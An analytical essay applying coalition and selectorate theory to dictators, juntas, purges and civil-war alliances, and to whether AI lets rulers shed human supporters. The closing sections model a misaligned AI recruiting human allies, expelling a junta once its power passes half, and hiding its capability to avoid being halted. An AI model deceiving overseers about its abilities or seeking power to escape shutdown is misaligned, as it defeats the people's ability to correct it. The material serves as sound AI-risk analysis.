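Nobody can count the supporters a dictator needs, so Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors scored W, the size of the winning coalition, from general features of a regime, such as whether soldiers run it and how openly it chooses its chief executive. Standard indices of democracy use several of the same features, which makes it hard to tell whether a result reflects coalition size or democracy in general. The political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the book's statistical correction for democracy introduced bias, and that many of the book's findings about coalition size did not hold without that correction. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors replied with new tests that they thought still supported much of the theory.

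Even if the results were undisputed, they would be weak evidence about whether winners drop partners. The tests relate W to outcomes such as economic growth, corruption and how long leaders last. They don't track what rulers do when they have more supporters than they need.

Jessica Weeks, who studies how authoritarian regimes behave in war, objected in 2014 that members of a small ruling group often owe their position to seniority or competence and would keep it under a new ruler. Their chance of keeping it is much higher than W/S, so the threat of replacement does little to keep them loyal. In the simplified model, raising that chance from 10 to 50 per cent raises the ruler's yearly spending from 110 to 182.

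### What a purge costs the ruler who orders it

The ruler can offer his supporters less than a challenger does because they trust him to keep them. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, points out that this assumption ignores purges, a defining feature of many dictatorships, in which a ruler or his colleagues forcibly remove a member of the ruling group. If supporters think the ruler is as likely to drop them as a challenger would be, he has to match the challenger's offer.

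The simplified model can be extended to cases in between. Suppose the ruler's supporters expect him to include them in any later year with probability q. He must then spend

m = R/(1 + (q − W/S) × δ/(1 − δ))

With ten supporters, 100 people to choose from and δ at 0.9, a ruler spends 110 units when his supporters are certain of keeping their places, 217 when they expect an even chance, and the whole 1,000 when they expect one in ten. A ruler who drops a surplus partner may therefore have to pay the others more, depending on what they infer. If they think he removed someone he no longer needed, and they know he needs them, their expected chance of keeping their places, q, hardly changes.

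Zeilberger reaches the odd conclusion that members of a ruling group may have reason to let a purge happen, because the ruler must offer them more when they are unsure of keeping their places. This holds only if the ruler still needs them and a challenger could make them an offer.

A ruler can also try to reassure people by limiting his own power. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, describe a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which a leader can recruit lieutenants only by accepting restrictions on himself, because otherwise they can't be sure he will reward them after he wins. Their support then depends on whether he observes the restrictions. But in a later model of Myerson's, the ruler gives his followers the best incentives by combining rewards for service with random purges. Such a ruler removes people he needs, so a purge doesn't always mean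 that its victim was surplus.

### Three officers who are afraid to expel each other

Selectorate theory has one ruler and many followers, but in a junta a small group of officers governs together, and some may be strong enough to remove the others. Gordon Tullock, the economist who had questioned Riker's assumption of pure conflict in 1962, conjectured in his 1987 book *Autocracy* that juntas tend to end in the rule of one man. The reasoning resembles Riker's. Some members can expel the rest and take what they had, and those who remain then face the same temptation.

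Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin replied in 2009 that this temptation can hold a junta together. Their argument assumes that members with more than half of the group's combined power can expel the rest, that an expelled member loses all his power, and that members prefer even a small share to being expelled.

Suppose three officers have powers of 3, 4 and 5, so any two of them outweigh the third. If the officers with 3 and 4 expel the one with 5, the officer with 4 can then expel the one with 3. Likewise, the officer with 5 would expel whichever officer helped him remove the other. The weaker partner in any expulsion would be the next to go, so he refuses to help and all three stay. By Riker's reasoning each of them is surplus, since the other two would still win without him.

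| Powers | Who stays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | all three | in every pair, the stronger would expel the weaker |
| 3, 3, 5 | the two with 3 | together they outweigh 5, and neither can then expel the other |
| 3, 4, 8 | the one with 8 | he outweighs the other two together |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | those with 3, 4 and 5 | together they have 12, and are then safe from each other |

The strongest member is not always safe. The officer with 10 has more power than any two of his colleagues combined, so none of them wants to be left alone with him, and the other three expel him.

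In Riker's example of five people sharing 100 units, three expel two, but a junta of five equally powerful members shrinks to four, one more than the number that can outvote the rest. Three equal members would not be safe from each other, because two could expel the third. Four are safe, because expelling one takes three of them, and one of those three would go next. In a parliament the threshold stays at three votes out of five, but expelled junta members lose their power, so the number needed to expel somebody falls as the group shrinks.

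If the officers with 3 and 4 could rely on a court or a constitution to stop them from expelling each other, they could safely remove the officer with 5 and divide his share. Without that protection, they need to keep him. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin concluded that ruling groups can be larger where institutions are weak, because the members of a smaller group couldn't trust each other's promises not to expel one another.

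The argument assumes that the officers know how much power each of them has and think two steps ahead, and that power stays with its owner. The Roman triumvirs Octavian, Antony and Lepidus shared power after Caesar's murder, and their partnership ended as Tullock would expect. In 36 BC Octavian didn't need Antony's help to remove Lepidus, because Lepidus's soldiers went over to Octavian. Five years later he defeated Antony. A balance of power among allies can disappear in a day when soldiers can change sides.

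Balanced groups do exist. Egorov and Sonin cite research by Newson and Trebbi, who argue that "winner-take-all" is a misleading description of authoritarian politics because many regimes rest on factions that can't defeat one another. Such a balance isn't evidence that the factions are friends, and it lasts only while their relative power stays about the same.

### Purging while the others are weak

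*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) disputes the long-standing view that dictators purge when they most fear a coup, arguing that the targets can usually see a purge happening and strike before it weakens them. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Officers refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours the army held the main state buildings and had arrested Sharif. Idi Amin overthrew President Obote of Uganda in 1971 after Obote tried to undermine him.

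Sudduth's model has two periods. In the first, the ruler decides how far to weaken the officers through a purge, and the officers then either stage a coup at once or wait. If they wait, the purge takes effect in the second period, when the ruler has to pay them enough to make a coup unattractive. The two sides are dividing resources that total 1. Fighting wastes some of these, so a successful coup gives the officers less than 1, say 0.8.

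Suppose a coup would succeed with probability 0.2 now and 0.6 next year, once the officers recover from a temporary weakness. If the ruler leaves them alone, he will have to pay them 0.48 next year (0.6 times 0.8). If he uses a purge to reduce next year's probability to 0.2, he will have to pay them only 0.16. The officers will tolerate that purge, because striking now would give them no better chance. The ruler therefore purges if doing so costs him less than the 0.32 he saves. If he reduced next year's probability further, to 0.15, the officers would strike at once. If their chance were already 0.6 this year, any purge would provoke a coup, so he would leave them alone.

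By this reasoning, a ruler purges his partners when they are weak but likely to become dangerous again. Sudduth argues that this happens just after a successful coup, because few officers are willing to attempt another so soon. The new ruler can then remove rivals, including people who put him in power.

To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record when rulers dismissed, replaced or demoted military officers and the civilians who ran security services. The data cover all 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Sudduth reports strong support for both predictions, that rulers purged more when coups were less likely to succeed and when they had recently come to power by a coup. This dataset comes closest to a general test among the evidence on whether winners drop their allies, because it includes rulers who purged nobody.

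The motives for these purges are still open to doubt. Baturo and Olar warn that research on dictators can lump purges together with ordinary reshuffles, and that it is not always clear which appointments are rewards and which are punishments. A new ruler may also dismiss officers who served his predecessor as a sensible precaution, but only the removal of people who helped him win bears on Riker's prediction. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* notes that purges also follow failed coups. This fits Sudduth's account if a failed attempt leaves the remaining plotters weak, but the ruler also has an obvious motive to punish.

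Goldring and Matthews (2024), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, argue that after a coup that changes the regime, a dictator gains most by purging those who helped him seize power, because they have shown that they are willing to overthrow a government. Purging people who command armed force is riskier, since he may need them against enemies outside the regime. Under this argument, a fellow plotter with no troops is in the most danger, because the ruler loses little protection by removing him.

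Competence can protect people too. The junior officers who took power in Egypt in 1952 had little experience of government and ambitious plans to transform the state. Ketchley and Wenig (2025) argue in *Purging to Transform the Post-Colonial State* that such rulers have to choose between removing possible threats and keeping the people who can carry out their plans. Riker's assumption of a fixed total doesn't hold for an official who makes the state work, because he adds to what the winners have to divide.

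### Why large ruling groups let it happen

In the example of officers with powers of 3, 4 and 5, an officer needs a willing helper to expel another. A ruler who already controls the police only needs the others to do nothing.

Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz argue in their 2018 book *How Dictatorships Work* that a dictator concentrates power most easily when the group that brought him in is divided. He can then deal with the factions separately, and none can credibly threaten to remove him. Their examples include the Derg, the military council that governed Ethiopia from the 1970s. As Zeilberger recounts, its factions fought, the losers were often imprisoned or executed, and by the end of the decade nearly all of its main founders were among the casualties.

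Scores that measure personal rule don't by themselves confirm that dictators shed their allies as they gain power. Wright's score combines eight measures, including whether the dictator personally controls the security services, whether he makes appointments purely for loyalty, and whether he purges the military. A rise in the score may therefore simply reflect a purge.

Even a united group may fail to resist, because its members leave the job to each other. Everyone is safer if somebody restrains the ruler, but whoever tries may be imprisoned or killed. Suppose successful resistance is worth 10 to each member, and one member can achieve it alone by giving up 5. The only member of a ruling group will resist, since 10 is more than 5. With more members, each is tempted to wait for another to act.

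If all members behave alike and none can be sure what the others will do, each resists just often enough to leave the others indifferent between resisting and waiting. That happens when the chance that everybody else stays passive is 0.5. The chance that nobody in a group of n resists is then 0.5 raised to the power n/(n − 1), which is 25 per cent for two members, 42 per cent for five and 46 per cent for ten.

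Data on coups give this idea some support. In 2,515 yearly observations of autocracies since 1946, military officers attempted fewer coups that would replace the leader but keep the regime when the ruling party was stronger, and party officials attempted fewer such coups when the military was stronger. We would expect both patterns if each group left resistance to the other. Distrust could also produce them, because officers may hold back for fear that the party will side with the ruler.

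Some further evidence suggests that distrust is not the whole explanation. Mechanised armies, which rely on armoured vehicles, find coups harder to stage, so party officials can count on them less. Party officials were somewhat more likely to attempt their own coup where armies were more mechanised. But coups are a crude measure of resistance, since colleagues can also obstruct a ruler quietly, and many rulers face no coup because their colleagues are content.

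The combined power of many colleagues could therefore protect a surplus partner, as it protects the three officers, but if a ruler removes members of a large group one at a time, each removal may be too small for any colleague to risk his life over.

### Civil wars: changing sides before anyone wins

A civil war with several armed groups comes closer to Riker's conditions than most politics, because the winners divide control of the state and a group outside the winning alliance may get nothing. Fotini Christia, in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), argues that armed groups look for an alliance large enough to win but small enough to leave each member a good share of power afterwards. They therefore change partners as their relative strength changes, whatever they have said about religion or ethnicity. Christia studied the wars in Afghanistan and Bosnia closely, compared 53 civil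 wars with several warring parties, and found that relative power explained alliances better than shared identity did.

Abdul Rashid Dostum, who led a mainly Uzbek force in northern Afghanistan, changed partners repeatedly. In 1992 he helped Ahmad Shah Massoud's forces take Kabul. By early 1994 he was fighting against them alongside Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, who had been their common rival. After the Taliban captured Kabul in 1996, he and Massoud joined forces again.

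These changes fit the prediction about forming small alliances, but the fear in the officers' example would produce them too. A group may be satisfied with the share a strong partner has offered and still leave because it expects him to turn on it after they win. It then leaves before anyone tries to expel it. Christia's evidence therefore supports the claim that alliances depend on power, but it is less useful for judging whether winners would have dropped a partner who wanted to stay.

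In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrew Mobutu Sese Seko in May 1997 with the help of Rwanda, Uganda and Angola. A Rwandan officer, James Kabarebe, became chief of staff of the new Congolese army. In July 1998 Kabila removed him and told the Rwandan troops to leave. A new war began within days. Kabarebe flew soldiers across the country to a base west of the capital, and Angola and Zimbabwe intervened to save Kabila.

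Philip Roessler and Harry Verhoeven, in *Why Comrades Go to War* (2016), trace the new war to distrust among the victors after Mobutu fell, which gave each side reason to act first. Kabila depended on foreign officers who could remove him. Rwanda's leaders feared that he would turn to their enemies, who had fled into Congo after the 1994 genocide.

The size principle explains why the quarrel became possible, since Kabila no longer needed all the power it had taken to remove Mobutu. The principle explains much less about why Kabila chose to break with Rwanda, whose troops were a danger to him as well as an expense. He needed allies just as much after dropping the Rwandans, and he survived because Angola and Zimbabwe, for their own reasons, took Rwanda's place.

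### Alliances between states

Riker's own cases, the victors of 1815, 1918 and 1945, gave mixed support at best to his claim that winning alliances fall apart. The political scientist Scott Wolford wrote about such alliances in a 2017 article, *The Problem of Shared Victory*. Countries that have beaten an enemy together still have to agree on a peace and keep to it after the enemy that made them cooperate has lost.

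The Balkan wars are an extreme example of that problem. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire in October 1912, took almost all of its territory in Europe, and signed a peace treaty with it at the end of May 1913. Serbia and Greece then allied against Bulgaria, which had the largest army of the four, in a dispute over Macedonia. Bulgaria attacked them a month after the peace treaty and lost most of the land it had hoped to keep. The three were dividing a fixed amount of territory, and no remaining enemy was strong enough to make them need each other. This matches Riker's conditions, and the two weaker partners combined against the strongest, as the officers with 3, 4 and 5 do against the one with 10.

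The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 had more than thirty members, most of whom the United States could have done without on the battlefield. They gave the war legitimacy, provided bases and paid most of its cost. When it ended, Kuwait's government got its country back. The coalition had no territory to divide, so expelling any of the surplus members would have gained the others nothing. The members went home without fighting each other.

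Two wars can't show how often winners fall out, but these two differ in the way we would expect from the theory. An ally who holds land the others could take is in more danger than one who contributed money and asks for nothing in return.

### Which allies are in danger

Winners drop partners under narrower conditions than Riker's arithmetic suggests. Victory must reduce the winner's need for help, as Mobutu's fall did for Kabila. The remaining winners must be able to take over the partner's share or escape the danger he poses. They must also expect not to be dropped next, or they will protect him out of the same fear that holds the three officers together. A strong outside enemy gives the winner a reason to keep even partners he distrusts, provided they can help him fight.

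Sudduth's results suggest that a ruler's allies are in the most danger soon after he seizes power, which fits Riker's idea that winners shed partners after they win. But Riker's winner drops a partner to take over his share, while Sudduth's ruler drops one who could become a threat. Only Riker's account gives a ruler a reason to drop a partner who is surplus but harmless.

Riker would expect the winners to expel a harmless partner and divide his share. In Sudduth's model, that share is already very small, because the ruler gives people shares according to the damage they could do. If the officers' chance of a successful coup never rises above 0.1, they can demand no more than 0.08, so a ruler who would lose more than that by purging them leaves them in place with almost nothing.

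The purge data can't show which of the two accounts is right, because Sudduth recorded only people with access to armed force, who are seldom harmless. The surplus parties in European cabinets, which may have lost ministries to their partners, are better evidence about harmless partners, but they still had seats to bargain with. A dictator's former ally usually has neither seats nor a legal opposition to join. His safety depends on whether he still controls something the ruler can't seize or replace, such as the loyalty of a regiment or a skill the state needs. The argument that AI reduces the number of supporters a ruler needs is largely about whether such things will keep their value.

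## 2025 to 2026: the argument that AI lets rulers manage with fewer supporters

A ruler can imprison a capable general, but he then loses the general's skill. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, described labour as something valuable that nobody can seize. She expects AI eventually to do most or all human work. People would then still own their labour but lose most of the leverage it gives them.

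The argument about rulers has four steps. It covers only AI that serves as a tool and obeys a person, not AI with its own aims.

1. A ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers to stay in power.
2. They can refuse his orders, do their work badly or leave.
3. AI systems and robots could do the same work and obey him without objecting.
4. He would then need fewer people, and some supporters he used to need would become surplus.

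History supports the claims about soldiers and officials. The claim about AI is a forecast.

### From refusal to replacement

Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people's reluctance to follow illegal or immoral orders has always limited what leaders can do. Soldiers in established democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect each other to do the same, so a plotter has little chance of recruiting them. Robots that obeyed one commander would remove that obstacle. A leader who took power with human help could then use AI to replace everyone who helped him, including his closest allies.

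In Riker's theory, winners drop a surplus partner to take over his share. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a leader can replace a partner with AI because the partner might refuse an order, so even an ally who asks for nothing could be replaced.

In episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk, Davidson gave the example of officers in Ghana who seized power but eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government because discontent had spread so widely. The officers had the weapons, but they also needed the cooperation of the people who kept the country running. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace those people. He adds that a leader who relies on human supporters has to give them a justification they can accept, and that obedient AI would remove much of that need too.

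MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, connect the argument to selectorate theory. They cite *The Logic of Political Survival* for the point that a dictator's supporters can abandon or overthrow him, and they expect loyal automated armies and bureaucracies to let leaders rely on a much smaller coalition. Human supporters can change their minds, but a ruler could store a copy of an AI model he trusted and keep replacing his workforce with fresh copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse are Hadshar's colleagues, so their agreement with her is not independent support.

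In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion by considering the rich. He writes that the owners of capital have always needed workers, and that a country's military power has depended on the size of its population. Human-level AI and humanoid robots would end both kinds of dependence, leaving elites little reason to pay for public education or a basic income. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences, and explores how it could happen without estimating its probability.

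*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their people because they depend on them. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and officials everywhere use some judgement in applying the rules. As AI takes over these jobs, the state's reasons for looking after people could weaken without anyone intending it.

### What the history supports

Moritz von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) examined the historical half of the argument by reviewing research on why elites had shared power. Governments that needed mass armies gave people the vote in return for military service, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. Employers who needed educated workers came to accept public education. Von Knebel found less support for the idea that elites gave way because they feared armed citizens, since gun ownership and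 democracy have little correlation across countries.

If von Knebel is right, ordinary people gained power mainly because they were useful, and automation threatens that usefulness. He warns, though, that democracies are recent, samples are small and other factors may explain the patterns. He also notes that oil makes the Gulf monarchies less dependent on their citizens, but the state still provides services to keep their support. So surplus people can still receive something if paying them costs little compared with the spoils.

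Two posts on the forum LessWrong add to the historical case. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that industrialisation gave ordinary people an unusual period of leverage. It gathered workers in cities, where they could strike together, and states came to depend on their taxes and willingness to fight. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that modern arms are so expensive that only states with broad popular support can afford enough to compete with other great powers, and that cheap mass-produced smart weapons could remove the need for that support.

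All these writers are discussing AI that didn't exist when they wrote. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar state that their scenarios require AI far beyond that of April 2025, and that most of the scenarios also require governments and armies to deploy it. They expect pressure to make AI follow the law, so they don't think it will obey leaders blindly by default. They worry that leaders will push for AI that obeys them personally, and get it in a crisis. Hadshar told Qureshi that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI advanced no further.

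### A thousand units and a hundred supporters

Suppose a ruler needs all 100 of his supporters to stay in power, and they split spoils of 1,000 units a year evenly, so each gets 10. AI then takes over the work of 90 of them, so the ruler needs only ten. If he drops the 90, the remaining ten get 100 each, which moves 900 units a year from the 90 to the ten.

The supporters also lose their power to stop the ruler. Before automation, any one of the 100 could bring him down by leaving, but afterwards, if he hasn't yet dropped anyone, 91 of them would have to leave together.

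The ruler doesn't have to pass the savings on to the remaining ten. In the simplified version of selectorate theory, he pays his supporters just enough to stop them from joining a challenger. Suppose he can choose his supporters from 1,000 people, and a unit paid next year is worth 0.9 units today. His savings depend on whom the AI would obey if he lost power.

| Whom the AI obeys | Supporters the ruler needs | Supporters a challenger needs | Yearly pay of each of the ruler's supporters | What the ruler keeps |
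|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no AI | 100 | 100 | 1.1 | 890 |
| Whoever is in power | 10 | 10 | 10.1 | 899 |
| This ruler only | 10 | 100 | 1.1 | 989 |

If the AI obeys whoever is in power, the ruler gains only 9 units by automating. A challenger would also need only ten people instead of 100 and could offer each of them ten times as much as before, so the ruler has to pay each of his ten about ten times as much. If the AI obeys only him, a challenger still has to recruit 100 people and divide 1,000 units among them, so the ruler can pay each of his ten no more than he paid before. Nearly all his savings come from the AI obeying only him, rather than from its ability to do the work.

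That result assumes a challenger pays all his recruits the same. If he could offer most of his money to one of the ruler's ten supporters, that supporter would become expensive to keep.

The ten who remain may also wonder whether the next version of the AI will replace them, so a ruler who automates part of his regime may pay more for loyalty than one who automates nothing. Suppose the AI obeys whoever is in power and the ten think they have only an even chance of keeping their places in any later year. The ruler then has to spend about 185 units a year to keep them, compared with 110 before he automated anything. He saves money only if they put that chance above 91 per cent.

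### Remote pilots and announced plans

In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with none of its soldiers on the battlefield. They steered armed ground vehicles and drones from a distance, according to Palladium's *War by Other Means* (2026). The attack shows that an army can risk fewer lives. It is weaker evidence that a commander needs fewer willing people, because a pilot can refuse an order just as a rifleman can. Most of these machines still need a constant link to an operator. Both sides have used fully autonomous drones that killed people, but Palladium describes full autonomy as only beginning to affect military strategy.

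*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) distinguishes between governments using AI to watch their officials and using it to replace them, a distinction that comes from work with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Much of the evidence for replacement is still only claims and plans. Russia's minister for digital development claimed in 2025 that AI could replace about half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years.

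Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, and that they need no salary and won't get arrested. They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked onto a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign.

Gunitsky's example of surveillance is Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, who were evidently still too useful, or too well connected, for local leaders to ignore. People a ruler depends on can use that dependence to block technology that would make them easier to control.

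Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six AI systems already in use in democracies and autocracies. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, reports that all six are used for mass surveillance, predictive policing or information manipulation. Such systems can make repression cheaper and extend its reach, but rulers still need people to make arrests.

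In Iran, the government had installed AI-driven cameras to find women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, report that the cameras could not stop millions from protesting in all 31 provinces in January 2026. To survive, the government still needed people willing to fire live ammunition, including foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

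Some evidence suggests that AI helps autocrats keep order. Félix, Duarte and colleagues, in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, note a correlation between AI use and a decline in social unrest. But governments with firm control may also be best able to buy and install such systems, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the decline AI caused.

### The people who keep the AI running

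Gunitsky objects to the idea of automated dictatorship because AI systems need a small staff of engineers and data scientists, who could become the supporters a ruler can't do without. Dictators have often preferred loyal mediocrities to capable subordinates who might overthrow them. With AI, a ruler may no longer have to choose between loyalty and ability when he appoints censors and clerks, but he would still face that choice with the people who run the AI if they have to be capable.

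A regime may be expensive even if the ruler needs only one engineer. In the simplified model with a budget of 1,000 units, the engineer would cost about 100 a year if any of 999 other people could do the job for the ruler or a challenger. An engineer whom every ruler would need could claim all 1,000, because a challenger could offer the whole budget and a permanent place. In McKelvey and Smith's theorem, an indispensable coalition member can claim the whole prize for the same reason.

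A ruler may also be unable to do without someone outside the government. Palladium argues that political power is moving from the people towards the companies that make the machines. Carvalho expects leading AI companies to be able to harm countries by denying them access to critical applications. If a ruler depends on a company's AI, its executives belong to the coalition he needs. Von Knebel notes that AI development is still limited by a shortage of skilled people, and that countries compete for them.

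Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that once AI can do AI research, the leaders of a project could replace their own researchers with it. Gunitsky spoke to a prominent researcher who expected AI systems to become fully autonomous soon, but Gunitsky himself is sceptical. As long as AI needs expert maintenance, automation replaces a large coalition with a smaller and more skilled one. If AI stops needing that maintenance, rulers could drop the engineers too.

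*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises another objection, that a machine only simulates loyalty and a ruler can't jail or frighten AI agents as he can officials. This matters if the AI doesn't follow its instructions, but a ruler has no need to frighten a machine that reliably does what he wants. The paper also predicts that AI will leave authoritarian states with more redundant and resentful citizens, which would add to the ruler's opponents just as he was dismissing his supporters.

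### What a ruler may fail to learn

Riker's information effect implies that AI should encourage a ruler to keep fewer supporters if it helps him identify who is loyal, and more if it leaves him less certain.

The political scientist Eddie Yang expects AI often to mislead an autocrat. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he argues that people who fear repression change their behaviour. This leaves less useful information in the data used to train the autocrat's AI, so the AI performs worse as repression increases. Yang's argument is a version of the economist Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma", in which repression hides discontent from the dictator. In *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2026), Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues point out that repression can also make the dictator's popularity unclear to the opposition, so his ignorance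 may not put him at a disadvantage.

Anastasopoulos and Lian stress false alarms. If a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, it will probably find all ten and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. The police can't investigate everyone on the list without angering many innocent people. Better AI would shorten the list, but people adapt to what it looks for by using coded language or leaving their phones at home.

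This problem is much smaller inside the ruling group. If the same system checks 1,000 officials, 50 of whom are disloyal, it will correctly flag about 50 and wrongly flag about ten, so most of those it flags are disloyal. Anastasopoulos and Lian's arithmetic is a strong objection to predicting revolts in a whole population, but a weak one to monitoring a minister whom the ruler already has reason to watch.

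The minister's better protection is his ability to tamper with the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that officials hide or inflate reports to please their superiors. In 2022, local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Officials who control a system's inputs can make it serve their purposes, and rulers may trust the result more because it looks objective.

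### When opponents have AI too

In a struggle for control of a country, the threshold for winning depends on what opponents can do. Suppose a ruler needs a weight of 100 to stay in power, each supporter adds one, and his AI adds 90. He needs ten supporters. If his opponents acquire AI that raises the threshold to 160, he needs 70.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this reasoning. They write that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had access to the same AI, because people could keep each other in check. They therefore recommend that AI developers share their most capable systems with several independent groups, that armies buy from more than one supplier, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. All three measures aim to ensure that a plotter would still need many people.

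But they expect access to narrow. By April 2025 only three companies had ever held the top score on a prominent test of AI's scientific knowledge, and the cost of training the best models was rising. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. If AI progress speeds up, a delay of a few months could leave everyone else far behind.

Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-government groups within two decades. Rulers would then have reason to keep sharing power with people who could harm them, but violent groups would have the weapons too. Anastasopoulos and Lian see tools that help citizens understand and evade surveillance as a safer change.

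A strong opponent also gives a ruler a reason to keep partners he could spare, as in Groseclose and Snyder's model of vote buying. If opponents have AI too, a ruler could therefore need more supporters and also have a reason to keep surplus ones.

### Why supporters might not stop it

Hadshar told Qureshi that the strongest objection to her view is that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including many members of today's elite. Soldiers, officials and rival companies would have reason to resist. The Chinese officials who got rid of Zero Trust show that such resistance can work.

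Hadshar gives several reasons why it might fail. AI could advance faster than institutions can respond, and people might not notice what was happening or might be distracted by war or unemployment. Large returns on investment could also make some of the elite rich enough not to resist. In the example of 100 supporters, timing is also a problem, because one supporter can stop the ruler before the AI is in place, but 91 have to act together afterwards, and by then each has more reason to leave the risk to someone else.

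A ruler who wanted to reassure his supporters would have to promise not to replace them later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI might make such promises enforceable, because people or countries could give it instructions they couldn't later withdraw. This would protect the supporters named in the promise, but it could put everyone else in more danger. For example, if the three officers of a junta stay together only because they distrust one another, two of them could bind themselves to each other in this way and safely expel the third.

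## Would an AI partner still need any human ally?

An AI with its own aims would be a member of the winning coalition and could claim part of the spoils. Tom Davidson, who has warned about rulers with obedient AI, has also described how a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers and users did not intend, could find human partners. It could offer ambitious people chances to gain power, and gain influence itself each time one of them accepted. Davidson calls this divide and rule and believes the Spanish conquistadors did something similar. He adds that anyone attempting a coup with AI would probably strengthen a misaligned AI unintentionally, for example by training systems to hide their loyalties or by carrying out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them.

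An AI would also have reasons to avoid this strategy. Any person it approached might report it, so a plot becomes riskier with each ally it needs. A very capable AI might also get most of what it wanted by earning money legally. These reasons are weaker if the recruits already hold office and think the plot is their own.

The AI might go on obeying its recruits after they had won because it still needed them, for example if other governments preferred to deal with a human leader. Its obedience would therefore not prove its loyalty, though the recruits might think it did.

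### A partner with power 6, then 13

Suppose an AI with a power of 6 joins the junta of three officers with powers of 3, 4 and 5, who stay together because in any pair the stronger would expel the weaker. As before, members with more than half of the group's combined power can expel the rest. The total is now 18, so an expulsion takes more than 9. The three officers have 12 together, so they can expel the AI, and afterwards they are as safe from one another as they were before it joined.

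All three officers gain by expelling the AI if members' shares are proportional to their power. The officer with 3 units of power gets 25 per cent of the spoils in the human group, but only 23 per cent if he and the officer with 4 side with the AI.

All three have to take part, though, because the two strongest have exactly 9. The AI can therefore save itself by winning over one or two of them. It could propose to the officers with 3 and 4 that they expel the one with 5. The three partners would win with 13 and could trust each other afterwards, since 3 and 4 together outweigh 6. Each of the two officers would get a share less than three percentage points below their share in the human group, so a modest gift in advance could persuade them.

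A single ambitious ally would be much worse off. The AI and the officer with 5 could expel the other two, but the AI would then outweigh him by 6 to 5 and could expel him too. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) show in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* that under majority rule groups of two are generally unstable for this reason, while groups of three can last. A would-be dictator whose only powerful partner is a misaligned AI would be in such a group of two.

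| Power of the AI | Combined power of the humans | What the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | the humans expel the AI and stay together |
| 10 | 12 | the same |
| 12 | 12 | all four stay, because neither side can expel the other |
| 13 | 12 | the AI expels all three |

Once its power passes 9, the AI outweighs any two of the humans combined, so no two of them can safely side with it. At 13 it has more than half of the total power and needs nobody's help or consent. The officers could have stopped it at any point before its power reached 12, but only by acting together.

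### What the example assumes

The officers might not know how much power the AI has, although the example assumes they do. They might put it at 6 when it is 13. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows why. Suppose people would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was, and such AIs are not too common. The AI will then hide its capability if what it gives up by hiding is less than the value of continuing to run multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and tests catch 30 per cent of such attempts, it will hide whenever that means giving up less than 70. An aligned AI that valued continuing would do the same, so even people who discovered the deception couldn't infer that the AI was misaligned.

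The example also assumes that everybody's power stays fixed. The officers who side with an AI of power 6 are safe only until its power passes 7, when it outweighs the two of them combined. If they expect it to grow, they have reason to expel it while they still can, even though the partnership might have benefited everyone for years. Mohseni points out that a binding promise about later shares would avoid this loss. But the AI may one day be able to outwit whoever enforces the promise, so Mohseni recommends building the means of enforcement while people can still halt the AI.

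In the example, the remaining members lose nothing by expelling someone, and the expelled member is left with no power. But an AI might have copies running on computers the officers didn't control. The officers might also depend on its work, so they would lose something by shutting it down.

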